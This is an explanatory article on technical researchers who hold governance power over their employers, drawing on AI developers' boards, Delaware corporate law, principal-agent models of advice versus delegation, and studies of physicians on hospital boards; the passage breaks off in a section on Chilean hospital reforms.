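# Technical researchers with governance power over their own employers

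## What does it mean for a researcher to hold governance power over an employer?

Governance power is a recognized right to receive information about an organization's decisions, advise on them, vote on them, stop them, or appoint the people who make them. Directors and shareholders usually hold it, but some organizations extend it to the people who do their technical work. At a company that builds AI models, for example, a researcher can sit on the board while reporting to an executive who sets her tasks and reviews her performance. When that executive presents the board with a plan to release a new model, she votes on it. She may know the model better than anyone else at the meeting, but her job depends on the executive whose plan she is voting on.

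The arrangement is older than AI. Hospitals seat physicians on their boards, some engineering organizations let safety engineers delay a launch, and German law gives employees of larger companies seats on the board that oversees management. These organizations gain overseers who understand the work but who also depend on the managers they oversee. Whether the benefit outweighs the drawback depends largely on which right the person holds and who granted it.

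### Boards, committees and executives

The legal details differ from place to place, but Delaware's are a convenient reference because many large American companies incorporate there, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors either manages a corporation's business or directs the people who do. In all but small companies, the board directs others. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, an explanatory page from the state, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's tasks. Executives, whom the statute calls officers, run the company from day to day and have the duties that the bylaws or the board give them.

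Executives therefore decide whether to release a particular model unless a rule gives that decision to the board, and such a rule may not exist. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to settle such questions. So the researcher can vote on Tuesday only if her board has kept the decision for itself.

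A researcher on the board usually has one vote, like every other director, though a company's charter may give some directors more votes than others. Unless the company's rules require more, a majority of all directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting, and three of them can pass a motion.

A board committee is a group of directors to whom the board delegates some of its work. It can exercise nearly all of the board's powers, except changing the bylaws and approving or recommending actions that the law requires stockholders to vote on. Only directors may sit on it. A researcher who sits on a "committee" may not be a director, though, because companies also use the word for groups of staff. A safety committee of employees has only the authority that the executives or the board give it, and whoever gave that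 authority can normally take it back.

### What a director owes, and to whom

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation's benefit and keeping private interests out of the decision. Care means deciding on adequate information, which includes reading critically what managers give the board. Courts enforce the duty of care leniently, finding a breach only when directors were grossly negligent. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that a board made carefully and in good faith, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it.

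A director owes neither duty to the people who chose them. A researcher elected by colleagues is not their delegate, and one picked by the chief executive owes the chief executive no favours as a director.

Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees about matters within those people's competence. At a technical company, most directors have little choice but to do so. A researcher on the board can see where a report is weak, but she is also the director least able to assess it as an outsider would, since she may have written it or may work for the person who did.

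An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company and has no material tie to it. Stock exchanges set the specific tests. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. It excludes anyone who, within the last three years, has been an employee of the company or has received more than $120,000 in direct compensation from it during any twelve months, not counting directors' fees and pensions. A researcher on her employer's board therefore never counts as an independent director, even if she exercises independent judgment.

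The same rules reserve the audit, compensation and nominating committees for independent directors, which would keep her from setting the chief executive's pay or screening candidates for the board. They don't require a safety committee, but a company that has one may put her on it. If one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, a company can skip the requirement that most directors be independent and the rules on compensation and nominating committees. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it applied to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a "controlled company" of this type under the rules of its own exchange, Nasdaq.

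Delaware applies a narrower test to deals in which a company's insiders have a stake. A director is "disinterested" in a given transaction if she is not a party to it, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who has such an interest. Employment can be such a relationship, but only if one would reasonably expect it to impair her objectivity. A researcher fails the exchange's test while she is employed and for three years afterwards, but she might still pass Delaware's when the board votes on a lease.

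### Five grades of power

A board seat is only one way to hold governance power, and not always the strongest. Governance rights fall into five grades. Stokel-Walker describes bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI that illustrate all but the plain vote.

| Grade | What the holder may do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Learn of a decision and see the material behind it | An observer attends meetings of OpenAI's commercial board without a vote |
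| Consultation | Give advice before the decision, which the decider may reject | OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides |
| Vote | Cast one of the votes that settle the matter | A director on a board of seven has one vote in seven |
| Stop authority | Halt a launch, release or training run until someone named in the rules lifts the halt | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds |
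| Appointment | Choose or remove the people who decide | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors |

A person can hold one grade of power in the table without holding the grades above it. For example, a person with stop authority may have no vote on anything, and a person who appoints directors may never see a test result. However, the other rights are of little use without information. A director who has not seen the safety test results can still vote on a release but has little basis for judging it.

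A researcher with a vote needs allies to prevail, while one with the power to halt a plan can act alone but has no say in what the company builds instead. The strength of this power depends largely on who can lift the halt. If the executive whose plan was stopped can lift it, the researcher has little more than a right to be consulted and to delay the plan. If the decision belongs to the board, the executive has to persuade the board to let the plan proceed.

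The power to appoint directors reaches furthest but works slowest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a blogger's account of the filing, reports that Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can replace directors who approve releases too readily, but they do not decide on the releases themselves. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

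All five grades describe formal authority, which is the right to decide or take part in deciding. A researcher's real authority, or actual influence over what happens, can be larger or smaller than their formal authority.

### Three kinds of holder

The same governance right can work differently depending on who holds it. The simplest case is an *employee whom management appoints*, such as when an executive names a researcher to a safety group or the board invites a chief scientist to become a director. Management can choose people for their expertise, but also for their agreeableness. Under Delaware law, the fact that someone with a stake in a deal nominated or voted for a director is not by itself evidence that the director is biased. But a manager who can give someone a role within the company can usually take it away, and both sides know this.

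An *employee whom colleagues elect* has a different constituency. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, describes how the staff of AI companies might choose a representative to the board or form elected councils to advise executives. Delaware law already allows a company's charter to give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect their own director, whom only those holders can then remove without cause. If employees held that class, an executive could not vote their representative off the board. This protects only the board seat, so the executive might still dismiss the representative as an employee.

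Employees can also vote directly. Anthropic planned to issue its staff, other than the co-founders, a class of stock that lets them vote only on limited matters and carries no claim on profits. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. This gives staff governance power, but they exercise it collectively and only occasionally, and it does not let researchers take part in directors' discussions about a release.

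The *outside expert* knows the field but does not work for the company, and serves as a comparison for the other two. The case for seating an employee is weak if a professor on a safety committee would notice the same problems and speak about them more freely, but stronger if the professor would miss them for lack of daily contact with the work. Outsiders also depend on whoever selects them and on the company, which controls most of what they see. Anthropic's founders, for example, helped choose the trust's first trustees, which Frazier thought could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

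It also matters what an "expert" is an expert in. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trust's four members as of October 2026: the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are distinguished outsiders, but none of those descriptions implies experience of training a large AI model, which a company's own researchers would bring.

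### Why AI companies are a special case

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their largest decisions depend on technical judgement to an unusual degree, because nobody specifies a model's abilities in advance. A developer commits money and computing power to a training run, then tests the resulting model to find out what it can do. The results need interpreting. A low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model cannot do it, or that the testers did not know how to draw the ability out. A safeguard that held for two weeks against a hired team may still fail against the public. A director with no background in the field can read a summary of these results, but has to trust someone else to judge whether it is sound.

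Knowledge of this kind does not give a researcher authority. *Researchers United?* argues that AI researchers are scarce enough to have great leverage over their employers, but concedes that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the executives control the budget.

Several of these companies are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen such companies that trade on public markets or plan to. The public benefit that Anthropic names is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.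 In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

A company's legal form changes what a researcher on its board may properly argue. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may weigh outsiders' interests only so far as doing so benefits stockholders financially, while directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh them regardless. In July 2026, a Delaware court concluded in *Drakes Landing*, a dispute over the rescue of the student lender MPower, that directors of a public benefit corporation therefore need not seek the best price for stockholders when they transfer control of the company.

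The duty to balance is looser than it sounds, though. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director satisfies it with any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. This protects a director who votes to delay a model on safety grounds as well as one who votes to release it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need to own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The law thus leaves the choice between safety and revenue almost entirely to the directors, provided they are informed and disinterested. A researcher can be informed more easily than most directors, but because the company employs her, it is questionable whether she is disinterested.

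### Conflict of interest, pressure and retaliation

A *conflict of interest* is a personal stake that could distort the judgement a role requires, whether or not anyone behaves badly. Delaware's definition of a material interest covers avoiding a detriment as well as a potential gain, so on a plain reading a director's wish to keep her job could count, as could her hope of a bonus. However, the legislature wrote that definition for deals between a company and its insiders, and a model release would not normally be one. Neither the New York Stock Exchange nor Delaware's law on public benefit corporations treats a director's stockholding as disqualifying by itself.

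The standard remedy is *recusal*, which means standing aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. In the MPower case, two existing lenders offered the company emergency money on terms that could raise their ownership from about 25% to about 85%. The directors appointed by the lenders' side stood aside from the vote, and a committee of three independent directors then examined and approved the offer. Recusal suited that situation because the conflict concerned only one transaction and other directors could judge the terms equally well. A researcher's conflict involves her superior, so it extends to every plan the superior brings. If she stands aside each time, the board loses her knowledge on the questions it wanted her for.

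*Pressure from superiors* is influence on a person's judgement by someone who controls that person's pay, duties or prospects. It operates before the decision and need not involve a threat. An executive can apply it by remarking that the whole team is counting on the launch. Recusal rules address little of this pressure because they deal with stakes that a director can declare, and an informal remark is hard to declare.

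*Retaliation* is punishment at work for raising a concern, and it ranges from lost duties to dismissal. The expectation of it can keep a researcher from objecting at all. It can also be difficult to identify. If the researcher votes against the release and is moved to a less important project a month later, the executive may be punishing her or may simply have reorganized the team, and she often can't prove which.

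## Why might inside expertise improve oversight, and when does bias cancel the gain?

When an insider recommends something to a board, the other directors cannot always tell whether the recommendation reflects knowledge or self-interest. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, usually by modeling a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who knows more but wants something slightly different. In a company, the board can be the principal and a researcher the agent.

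### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how a person can have the formal right to decide but lack real authority because they lack information. A principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that neither party would choose without information. Each party can investigate what the projects are worth. More effort raises the chance of learning everything, but a party that fails learns nothing.

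A principal who learns the facts picks the option she prefers. If only the agent learns them, he recommends the option he prefers, and she approves it because she expects it to be better than doing nothing and cannot identify a better one herself. The agent then has real authority without any formal authority. Boards are prone to this. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it.

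An agent investigates more when the principal gives him the formal right to decide. While she can overrule him, his findings matter only when she has not reached her own view, so the more she investigates, the less reason he has to do so. Once she can no longer overrule him, he gains more from investigating. But she loses control when both know the facts and disagree, and she also investigates less than before.

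A hypothetical example compares the gain from a researcher's effort with the loss from her bias. Suppose a board has a 20% chance of working out the best plan by itself, a researcher has a 50% chance, and the researcher's favourite plan is worth, on average, 80% as much to the board as the board's own favourite. Without counting the effort involved, the board can expect 52% of the best possible value if it keeps the decision, and 50% if it hands the decision over and nobody's effort changes. The drop is small because who decides matters only when both have learned the facts, which happens one time in ten. If the right to decide motivates the researcher to raise her chance from 50% to 70%, the board can expect 62%, provided it doesn't reduce its own effort.

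On this account, a principal should delegate decisions that matter relatively little to her and a lot to the agent, on which she can trust him, and that are new enough that she has little expertise. Releasing a frontier model is new enough to meet the last condition, but it matters too much to the principal to meet the first. The account therefore doesn't settle whether researchers should generally control releases, but it suggests that a board that keeps the right to decide will often follow the researchers anyway.

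Urgency makes it more likely that whoever writes a proposal will have real authority over the decision. In one version of the model, the principal can investigate only after the agent has made a proposal, and every week she spends investigating delays the product by a week. The shorter the product's commercial life, the sooner she gives up and approves. If a new AI model will be out of date within months, a board has a commercial reason to review it only briefly.

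The right to overrule people can also make them withhold information. An agent may know something that would help the principal investigate, such as which plans deserve a closer look. If their aims are far apart, the agent has reason to withhold it, because a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule the agent. If their aims are close, the agent loses little by sharing it, and being a subordinate may even encourage the agent to do so. A researcher whom the board only consults is therefore most likely to withhold information when she disagrees with the board most, which is also when the board would learn most from her.

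All this applies to work in which nobody knows beforehand which choice is wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast such work with cases where the offence is known, such as embezzlement, and closer checking simply improves behaviour. Safety work at an AI company includes both. A board can check whether a team ran the tests that company policy requires without giving the team less reason to run them. The argument for giving researchers more authority is stronger when they must think of dangers that no test covers, because that takes initiative.

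### How much bias is too much?

Aghion and Tirole ask how authority affects what an expert learns. In related work, researchers assume the expert already knows the answer and ask what a principal should do if she cannot fully trust him. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an expert will reveal when his preferences differ from the principal's. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, used their framework to compare asking the expert for advice with letting him decide. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, solved a simple case that gives exact numbers.

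Suppose a board must decide how many people may use a new model in its first month. The right number lies between zero and one million, and the board considers every number in that range equally likely. The researcher knows the right number but wants a larger launch, perhaps because she owns shares in the company. The number she prefers exceeds the right one by *b* million. The board's loss is the square of the error, so a miss of 200,000 users is four times as bad as a miss of 100,000.

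A board that decides alone does best by picking the midpoint, 500,000. Its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 289,000 users. If the board lets the researcher decide, she overshoots by exactly *b*, so the loss is *b*².

Advice is more complicated, because the researcher knows that the board will interpret what she tells it. If the board took her reports at face value, she would add *b* to the true number. The board would expect this and subtract *b*, so she would add more. Precise reports therefore aren't credible, though vague ones can be. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert ends up reporting only which of several ranges contains the truth.

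With a bias of 0.1, or 100,000 users, the researcher can credibly tell the board whether the right number is below or above 300,000. The board responds to "low" with 150,000 and to "high" with 650,000, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the right number is exactly 300,000, the researcher wants 400,000, which is equally far from both responses, so she has no reason to prefer either report. Below 300,000 she prefers the low response and above it the high one, so she reports the range truthfully.

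In general, the board's expected loss from advice is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3,

where *N* is the number of ranges. The model allows several values of *N*, and the usual assumption is that the two parties settle on the most informative one: the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. A larger bias therefore means fewer ranges. The term 1/(12*N*²) is what the board would lose if the ranges were equally wide, since it still has to guess within whichever range the researcher names. The other term is the extra loss because they are not. Each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*, and the board guesses badly in the wide ones.

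The table gives the board's expected loss for several levels of bias. In the last column, the researcher decides but may not exceed a limit the board sets beforehand.

| Bias (*b*) | Board decides alone | Board takes advice | Researcher decides | Researcher decides under a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
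| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

At a bias of 0.1, the board's loss from delegating the decision to the researcher is about a third of its loss from taking advice, which is much smaller than its loss from deciding alone. At a bias of 0.25 or more, *N* falls to 1 and advice conveys nothing. Delegating still beats deciding alone up to a bias of about 0.289. At 0.3, the loss from delegating is 0.090, so the board would do better to ignore the researcher and pick the midpoint.

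On these assumptions, expertise improves the decision as long as the expert's bias is smaller than the board's own typical error. The case for an insider therefore weakens as the board gets better information from elsewhere. If outside tests narrowed the right number to a range 200,000 wide, the board's expected loss from deciding alone and choosing the midpoint would drop to 0.003, and the expected loss from letting a researcher with a bias of 0.1 decide would be three times as large.

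A limit helps at every level of bias. The best limit in this example is 1 − *b*, so a researcher with a bias of 0.3 may admit up to 700,000 users. She still overshoots when the right number is low, but the limit restrains her when the right number is high. The board's loss falls from 0.090 to 0.054, and delegation remains worthwhile until the bias reaches 0.5. But the board has to know the size of the bias to set the best limit.

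Dessein found that keeping a right to veto the researcher's choice usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025) explain in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design* that an agent who expects a veto starts to distort her proposals again. The researcher shapes her proposal to get it past the board, so the board loses some of the information it delegated to obtain. A limit set in advance avoids this problem because her reports cannot change it.

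### When advice is good enough

Delegation does so well in this example partly because the board chooses from a continuous range. Many safety decisions are closer to a choice between two options, releasing the model or holding it back. The researcher can then only recommend one or the other. If the board follows her advice, the outcome is the same as if she had decided, and if her bias is so large that the board would do better alone, it can disregard her. A board with two options therefore never does worse by taking advice than by delegating, as long as the researcher knows the same things either way. Giving her a binding right to stop a release needs another justification, such as the extra effort that Aghion and Tirole describe, or doubts about the board itself.

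What a researcher knows may well depend on whether she decides or advises, though not always in the direction that Aghion and Tirole suppose. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to learn about. An expert who will make the decision finds out which option he would like best and chooses it. An expert who has to persuade someone else may do better to gather information equally useful to both, because the decision-maker discounts anything that serves only the expert. In such cases, advice works better than delegation. A researcher with the final say over a launch might study whether it would suit her own project, while one who has to convince the board would have to study the questions the directors care about.

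Dessein's result also depends on the principal knowing the size and direction of the expert's bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, note that it can also fail when the expert is not fully informed or when the decision-maker has private information too. Several of these problems probably apply to boards of AI companies. A researcher may share the board's aims on most releases but differ sharply on the one that uses her own method, and the directors may not know which release that is.

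Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested such a case in the laboratory. A manager had to choose among three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations both wanted the same project, but in the fourth their interests were opposed. The experimenters varied how likely the fourth situation was. Managers could make the decision themselves after hearing a message from the worker, let the worker decide, or let the worker decide with some projects excluded.

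In the experiment, workers almost always told the truth when their interests agreed with the managers' and distorted it when they conflicted. Their messages were still more informative than the theory's simplest predictions. Managers often kept the decision and relied on what workers told them, but whether they did so was not consistently related to how well interests were aligned. Managers who delegated ruled out more projects as conflict became more likely. These results support limiting an expert's discretion, but they give less reason to think a biased insider's advice is nearly worthless. Because no worker had a career to protect, the experiment cannot show how candid people are when the listener also controls their future.

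The researchers suspect that a few trusting managers helped keep the messages informative. Ottaviani's model shows how this could happen. When an adviser cannot tell whether the listener will take a report literally, the adviser exaggerates by a predictable amount, which a listener who understands this can subtract. If half of all listeners are naive, a researcher with a bias of 0.1 reports a number that is 200,000 too high. An alert board subtracts the excess and recovers the true number, but a naive board accepts the report as it is. This suggests that technical directors can help the rest of the board discount an executive's optimism, even without special powers.

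### Directors who work for the chief executive

Unlike the expert in these models, a researcher on a board reports to someone who also appears before the board. Several models of boards account for this by adding a chief executive. In Charu Raheja's 2005 model, inside directors know which of the chief executive's projects are poor, but they depend on the chief executive and may share in the benefits. Outside directors are independent but less informed, and checking a project takes them effort. The board learns the truth if insiders have a reason to reveal it. Here the reason is promotion, because outsiders influence who becomes the next chief executive and can favour an insider who speaks up.

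The chance to run the company is a stronger incentive for candour for a finance director than for a researcher, who may not want the job and may have little chance of being offered it. The outside directors would need another way to encourage her to be candid, such as influence over her pay or the power to protect her from dismissal. Otherwise, the board would have a member who knows the facts but little assurance that she would share them.

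Milton Harris and Artur Raviv took a more favourable view of insiders in 2008. In their model, inside and outside directors each know something the other side doesn't, and whichever side controls the board can make the decision itself or leave it to the other. They found that shareholders are better off with insiders in control when the insiders' information is valuable enough to outweigh the harm from their bias, much as in the numerical example above.

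The chief executive can withhold information too. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) starts from the board's two jobs, advising and monitoring management. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also helps the board monitor more closely. An independent board monitors harder, so the chief executive may tell it less. A board friendlier to management can therefore serve shareholders better, because the chief executive tells it more.

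A researcher-director might avoid this problem, since she learns much about a model from her own work rather than from the chief executive's presentation. But if she passes on what she knows, the chief executive may start to keep her out of meetings or move her to a project where she sees less. She would then lose the information that justifies her seat, even while she remains on the board.

These models are difficult to test against real companies. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach stress that a board's membership and its behaviour influence each other. A company with complicated technology may both appoint more insiders and perform differently for reasons unrelated to them. A simple comparison of companies with and without inside directors therefore reflects how companies choose directors as well as what the directors achieve.

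### Expertise as more than information

In all of these models, an expert is valuable because she knows facts that others lack. Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, makes a broader claim in her theory of expert leadership, which is that organizations perform better under leaders who know the core business deeply. Examples are a university led by an accomplished scholar and, in her best-known data, a hospital led by a physician. Such leaders understand the work when they choose strategy. They can judge the quality of what their staff produce, set standards that staff respect, and create the conditions that specialists need. Their reputation helps attract other good people.

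If Goodall is right, a board cannot get the full benefit of a researcher's expertise by asking for reports. Someone who has trained large models may sense that a test result is too good to be true, or recognize which of twelve open problems should delay a launch. That judgement is hard to put into a report that others can act on. Researchers may also accept a delay more readily from a respected colleague than from a lawyer or an investor.

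However, the theory is about leaders, who have powers that a researcher with one board seat lacks. A physician who runs a hospital hires the staff and sets the budget. A researcher-director can bring credibility and judgement to the boardroom, but her own manager still sets the conditions of her work. Expertise also does not remove bias. A leader who has spent twenty years in a field may favour its usual methods and think well of its ambitions.

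### What the models leave out

The table measures every loss by the board's own aims, but a board can be biased too. Suppose it favours launches 100,000 users larger than the public interest would justify, and a researcher wants them 100,000 users smaller than the board does. If she decides, the board counts a loss of 0.010, but the public loses nothing. Someone who doubts that a company's directors will give enough weight to safety may want to empower a researcher because she disagrees with them.

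The models also treat *b* as fixed. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that a principal might bring an agent's aims closer to her own through recruitment, training or career design. In a company, executives usually control these things and can use them to move the researcher's aims away from the board's. An executive who wants a large launch can promise a promotion or hint at a reorganization. If this raises the researcher's bias from 0.1 to 0.3, the board's loss from letting her decide rises from 0.010 to 0.090, which is more than it would lose by deciding without her.

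The board may not notice that her bias has grown. Suppose it takes her advice instead of delegating, and still believes her bias is 0.1. It continues to answer "low" with 150,000 and "high" with 650,000, but she now reports "high" whenever the right number is above 100,000. The board's expected loss rises from 0.031 to 0.071. Taking advice is therefore worse for the board than delegating when she is free of pressure, but better once an executive has secretly pressured her. Which arrangement is safer depends on how well the company protects her, a factor the standard comparison leaves out.

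Finally, the expert in the worked example knows the right answer. A board might hope to get closer to this ideal by consulting several researchers, and theory gives some support for that. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that a decision-maker can sometimes get the full truth from two biased experts by comparing their reports. If the reports disagree, she takes an action that both experts dislike, so neither gains by lying alone. But this works only because both experts know the truth.

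Researchers at one company often have similar training, use the same tests and read the same results, so they may also make the same mistakes. Suppose that each has a bias of 0.1 and also typically misjudges the right number by 300,000 users without realizing it. The board would then lose 0.100 by letting one of them decide, compared with 0.083 by deciding alone. If ten of them made independent mistakes, most of the errors would cancel, and the board would lose only 0.019 by following their average. If all ten made the same mistake, the loss would stay at 0.100, and their agreement would make the board more confident in the wrong number. An outsider who knows less about the model but learned the subject elsewhere could be more useful to the board than an eleventh insider.

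## Do hospitals do better with physicians on their boards?

Researchers have studied hospitals more than most organizations in which technical experts help govern their own workplace. Physicians sit on many hospital boards and run some hospitals as chief executives, and public agencies publish death rates and other measures of care that researchers can use to compare hospitals. Hospitals with more physicians on their boards tend to score better on these measures, but it is much less clear that the physicians are the reason. In the most careful recent studies, which cover executives rather than directors, being a physician gave little advantage in itself.

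### Physicians as chief executives

The best-known evidence is about chief executives, who have far more power than a director with one vote. Goodall, whose theory of expert leadership predicts that physicians will run hospitals better, published the first figures in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011). She took the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care) from a 2009 media ranking and traced the careers of their 300 chief executives. Among these hospitals, those run by physicians ranked higher by a statistically significant margin. The American Association for Physician Leadership puts the difference in quality scores at about 25%. Goodall warned that a snapshot like this does not establish that physicians outperform professional managers.

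Part of the difference may come from the ranking. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* (Sarto and Veronesi, 2016), a review of the field, reports that the ranking's quality index combined death rates and resources with a survey of reputation. An eminent physician is likely to be well known to the specialists who answer such surveys, which could raise a hospital's rank without any change in its care. Causation may also run the other way, because a famous hospital can attract eminent physicians to run it. That explanation doesn't fit some hospitals well, such as the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic, which ranked first and second in 2016. Physicians have run both for about a century, since long before anyone ranked them. But because both have always had physician chiefs, their records don't show how they would have done under someone else.

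*Does physician leadership affect hospital quality, operational efficiency, and financial performance?* (Tasi, Keswani and Bozic, 2017) covers the 115 largest American hospitals. Hospitals in systems led by physicians had higher ratings in every specialty and filled more of their beds, but their revenue and profit margins did not differ from those of the other hospitals. The ratings came from *U.S. News and World Report*, which also published the ratings Goodall used, so the study repeats Goodall's finding but has the same main weakness.

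*Do Hospitals Led by Physician CEOS Have Better Leapfrog Scores?* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2021) found no advantage with a different measure, the A-to-F safety grades that the Leapfrog Group gives to American hospitals. Of 1,926 hospitals with grades in both halves of 2017, 139 had a physician as chief executive. Their grades were no better or worse than the others', even after adjusting for region and for size, which could have skewed the comparison because physicians tended to run larger hospitals and larger hospitals had lower grades. The study covers only one year, only about a third of hospitals had grades, and with so few physician chief executives it could have missed a modest effect.

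In Germany, the answer varied with the type of care. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance revisited* (Kaiser, Schmid and Schlüchtermann, 2020) matched similar hospitals within a sample of 370. Hospitals with physician chiefs had fewer deaths from pneumonia and more satisfied patients. Those whose chiefs had studied business or economics had better results for hip and knee surgery, and probably better finances. The surgery results suggest that medical knowledge at the top doesn't improve care in general.

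### Physicians on boards

A seat on the board is closer to what a researcher-director would have. In the most detailed study, *Clinicians on the board* (2013), Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas traced the qualifications of directors at hospital trusts in the English National Health Service (NHS). Trusts are public bodies that run one or more hospitals and have boards much like those of companies. The study covers three years to 2009, with 57 trusts in the first year and 102 in the last, for a total of 240 yearly observations. Most of the clinicians on these boards held executive posts, so they worked for the organization they helped to govern.

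A regulator rated each trust's quality from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent). On average, doctors made up 15% of the board at trusts with the top rating and 11% at trusts with the lowest, although the lowest group had only eight observations. After adjusting for factors such as a trust's size and the population it served, the researchers estimated that raising the share of doctors from 8.3% to 18.2% would raise the chance of a top rating from 23% to 30%. That is the difference between one doctor on a board of twelve and two on a board of eleven. The law already required each board to have a medical director, so the added doctor would usually be the second.

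Having nurses or other health professionals on the board made no detectable difference to the ratings. They know a great deal about daily care, so directors may need standing as well as knowledge. Doctors have traditionally dominated decisions about treatment and spending, and other doctors may be more willing to carry out a policy that a doctor has backed. However, the estimate for nurses was also positive, and too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of doctors.

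Critics had complained that the official ratings relied on trusts' self-assessments and that trusts gamed the ratings, so the researchers repeated the analysis with death rates. Trusts with more doctors on their boards again did better. In the version with the most controls, the figures imply that the same extra doctor was associated with a mortality ratio about six points lower, on a scale where 100 means as many deaths as expected. That is a large difference to attribute to one director, which suggests that well-run trusts may also appoint more doctors.

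Veronesi and colleagues tried to exclude this possibility. They used each year's board to explain the next year's rating and found the same pattern. But a lasting feature of a trust, such as spare money or a habit of listening to medical staff, could lead to both more doctors on the board and better ratings, and a one-year delay does not rule that out. They also used a statistical method that considers only the differences in doctors' share of board seats that stem from two outside factors, the chief executive's background and the size of the population served. The method works only if those factors affect quality solely through the doctors' share. In Goodall's theory, a chief executive's background affects quality directly, so anyone who accepts it has reason to reject this test.

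Two American studies found similar results. Bai and Krishnan (2015) compared 142 nonprofit hospitals in California. Hospitals with no physician on the board scored three to five percentage points lower on recommended care for heart failure and pneumonia and on preventing surgical infections. These scores measure whether staff followed the right steps, not whether patients recovered. Hospitals with no physician on the board may also be unusual in other ways, such as being small or remote.

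*The Relationship Between Governing Board Composition and ... Outcomes* (Reimold, Faridi and colleagues, 2021) examined accountable care organizations. These are groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for the cost and quality of care for a set of patients in Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Physicians dominated most of the boards, and the researchers concluded only that physician involvement may be important for meeting quality goals. *Medicare Accountable Care Organizations of Diverse Structures Achieve Comparable Quality and Cost Performance* (Comfort, Shortell and colleagues) sorted 204 such organizations by type and found that those led by physicians did about as well as the others.

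Sarto and Veronesi found 19 quantitative studies of clinicians in hospital leadership up to mid-2015, and most of them reported benefits. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 84% of the studies examined hospitals at a single point in time and four of the 19 were the reviewers' own. The largest study, by Succi and Alexander, covered 1,220 American hospitals and found higher operating costs per admission where physicians took part in management and governance. The review supports the claim that physicians on boards and better care often go together, but repeated comparisons at a single point in time cannot show which causes the other.

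### What happens when leaders or incentives change

Stronger evidence comes from changes that hospitals did not choose in response to their own performance. In Chile, senior officials used to appoint public hospital heads at their discretion, and in 2004 doctors held 99% of these posts. A reform then raised pay by about 25% and introduced open competition, with a recruitment firm scoring the candidates. Hospitals joined the new system at different times. In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Muñoz and Otero (2025) compared the 88 hospitals that adopted it between 2005 and 2019 with hospitals that had not yet done so.

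Over the three years after adoption, deaths in hospital fell by about 8%, from an average of 2.6% of admissions. Before adoption, death rates at the two groups of hospitals had moved in parallel. Healthier patients do not explain the fall, since patients in the Chilean public system cannot choose their hospital, and deaths did not rise at neighbouring hospitals or at home.

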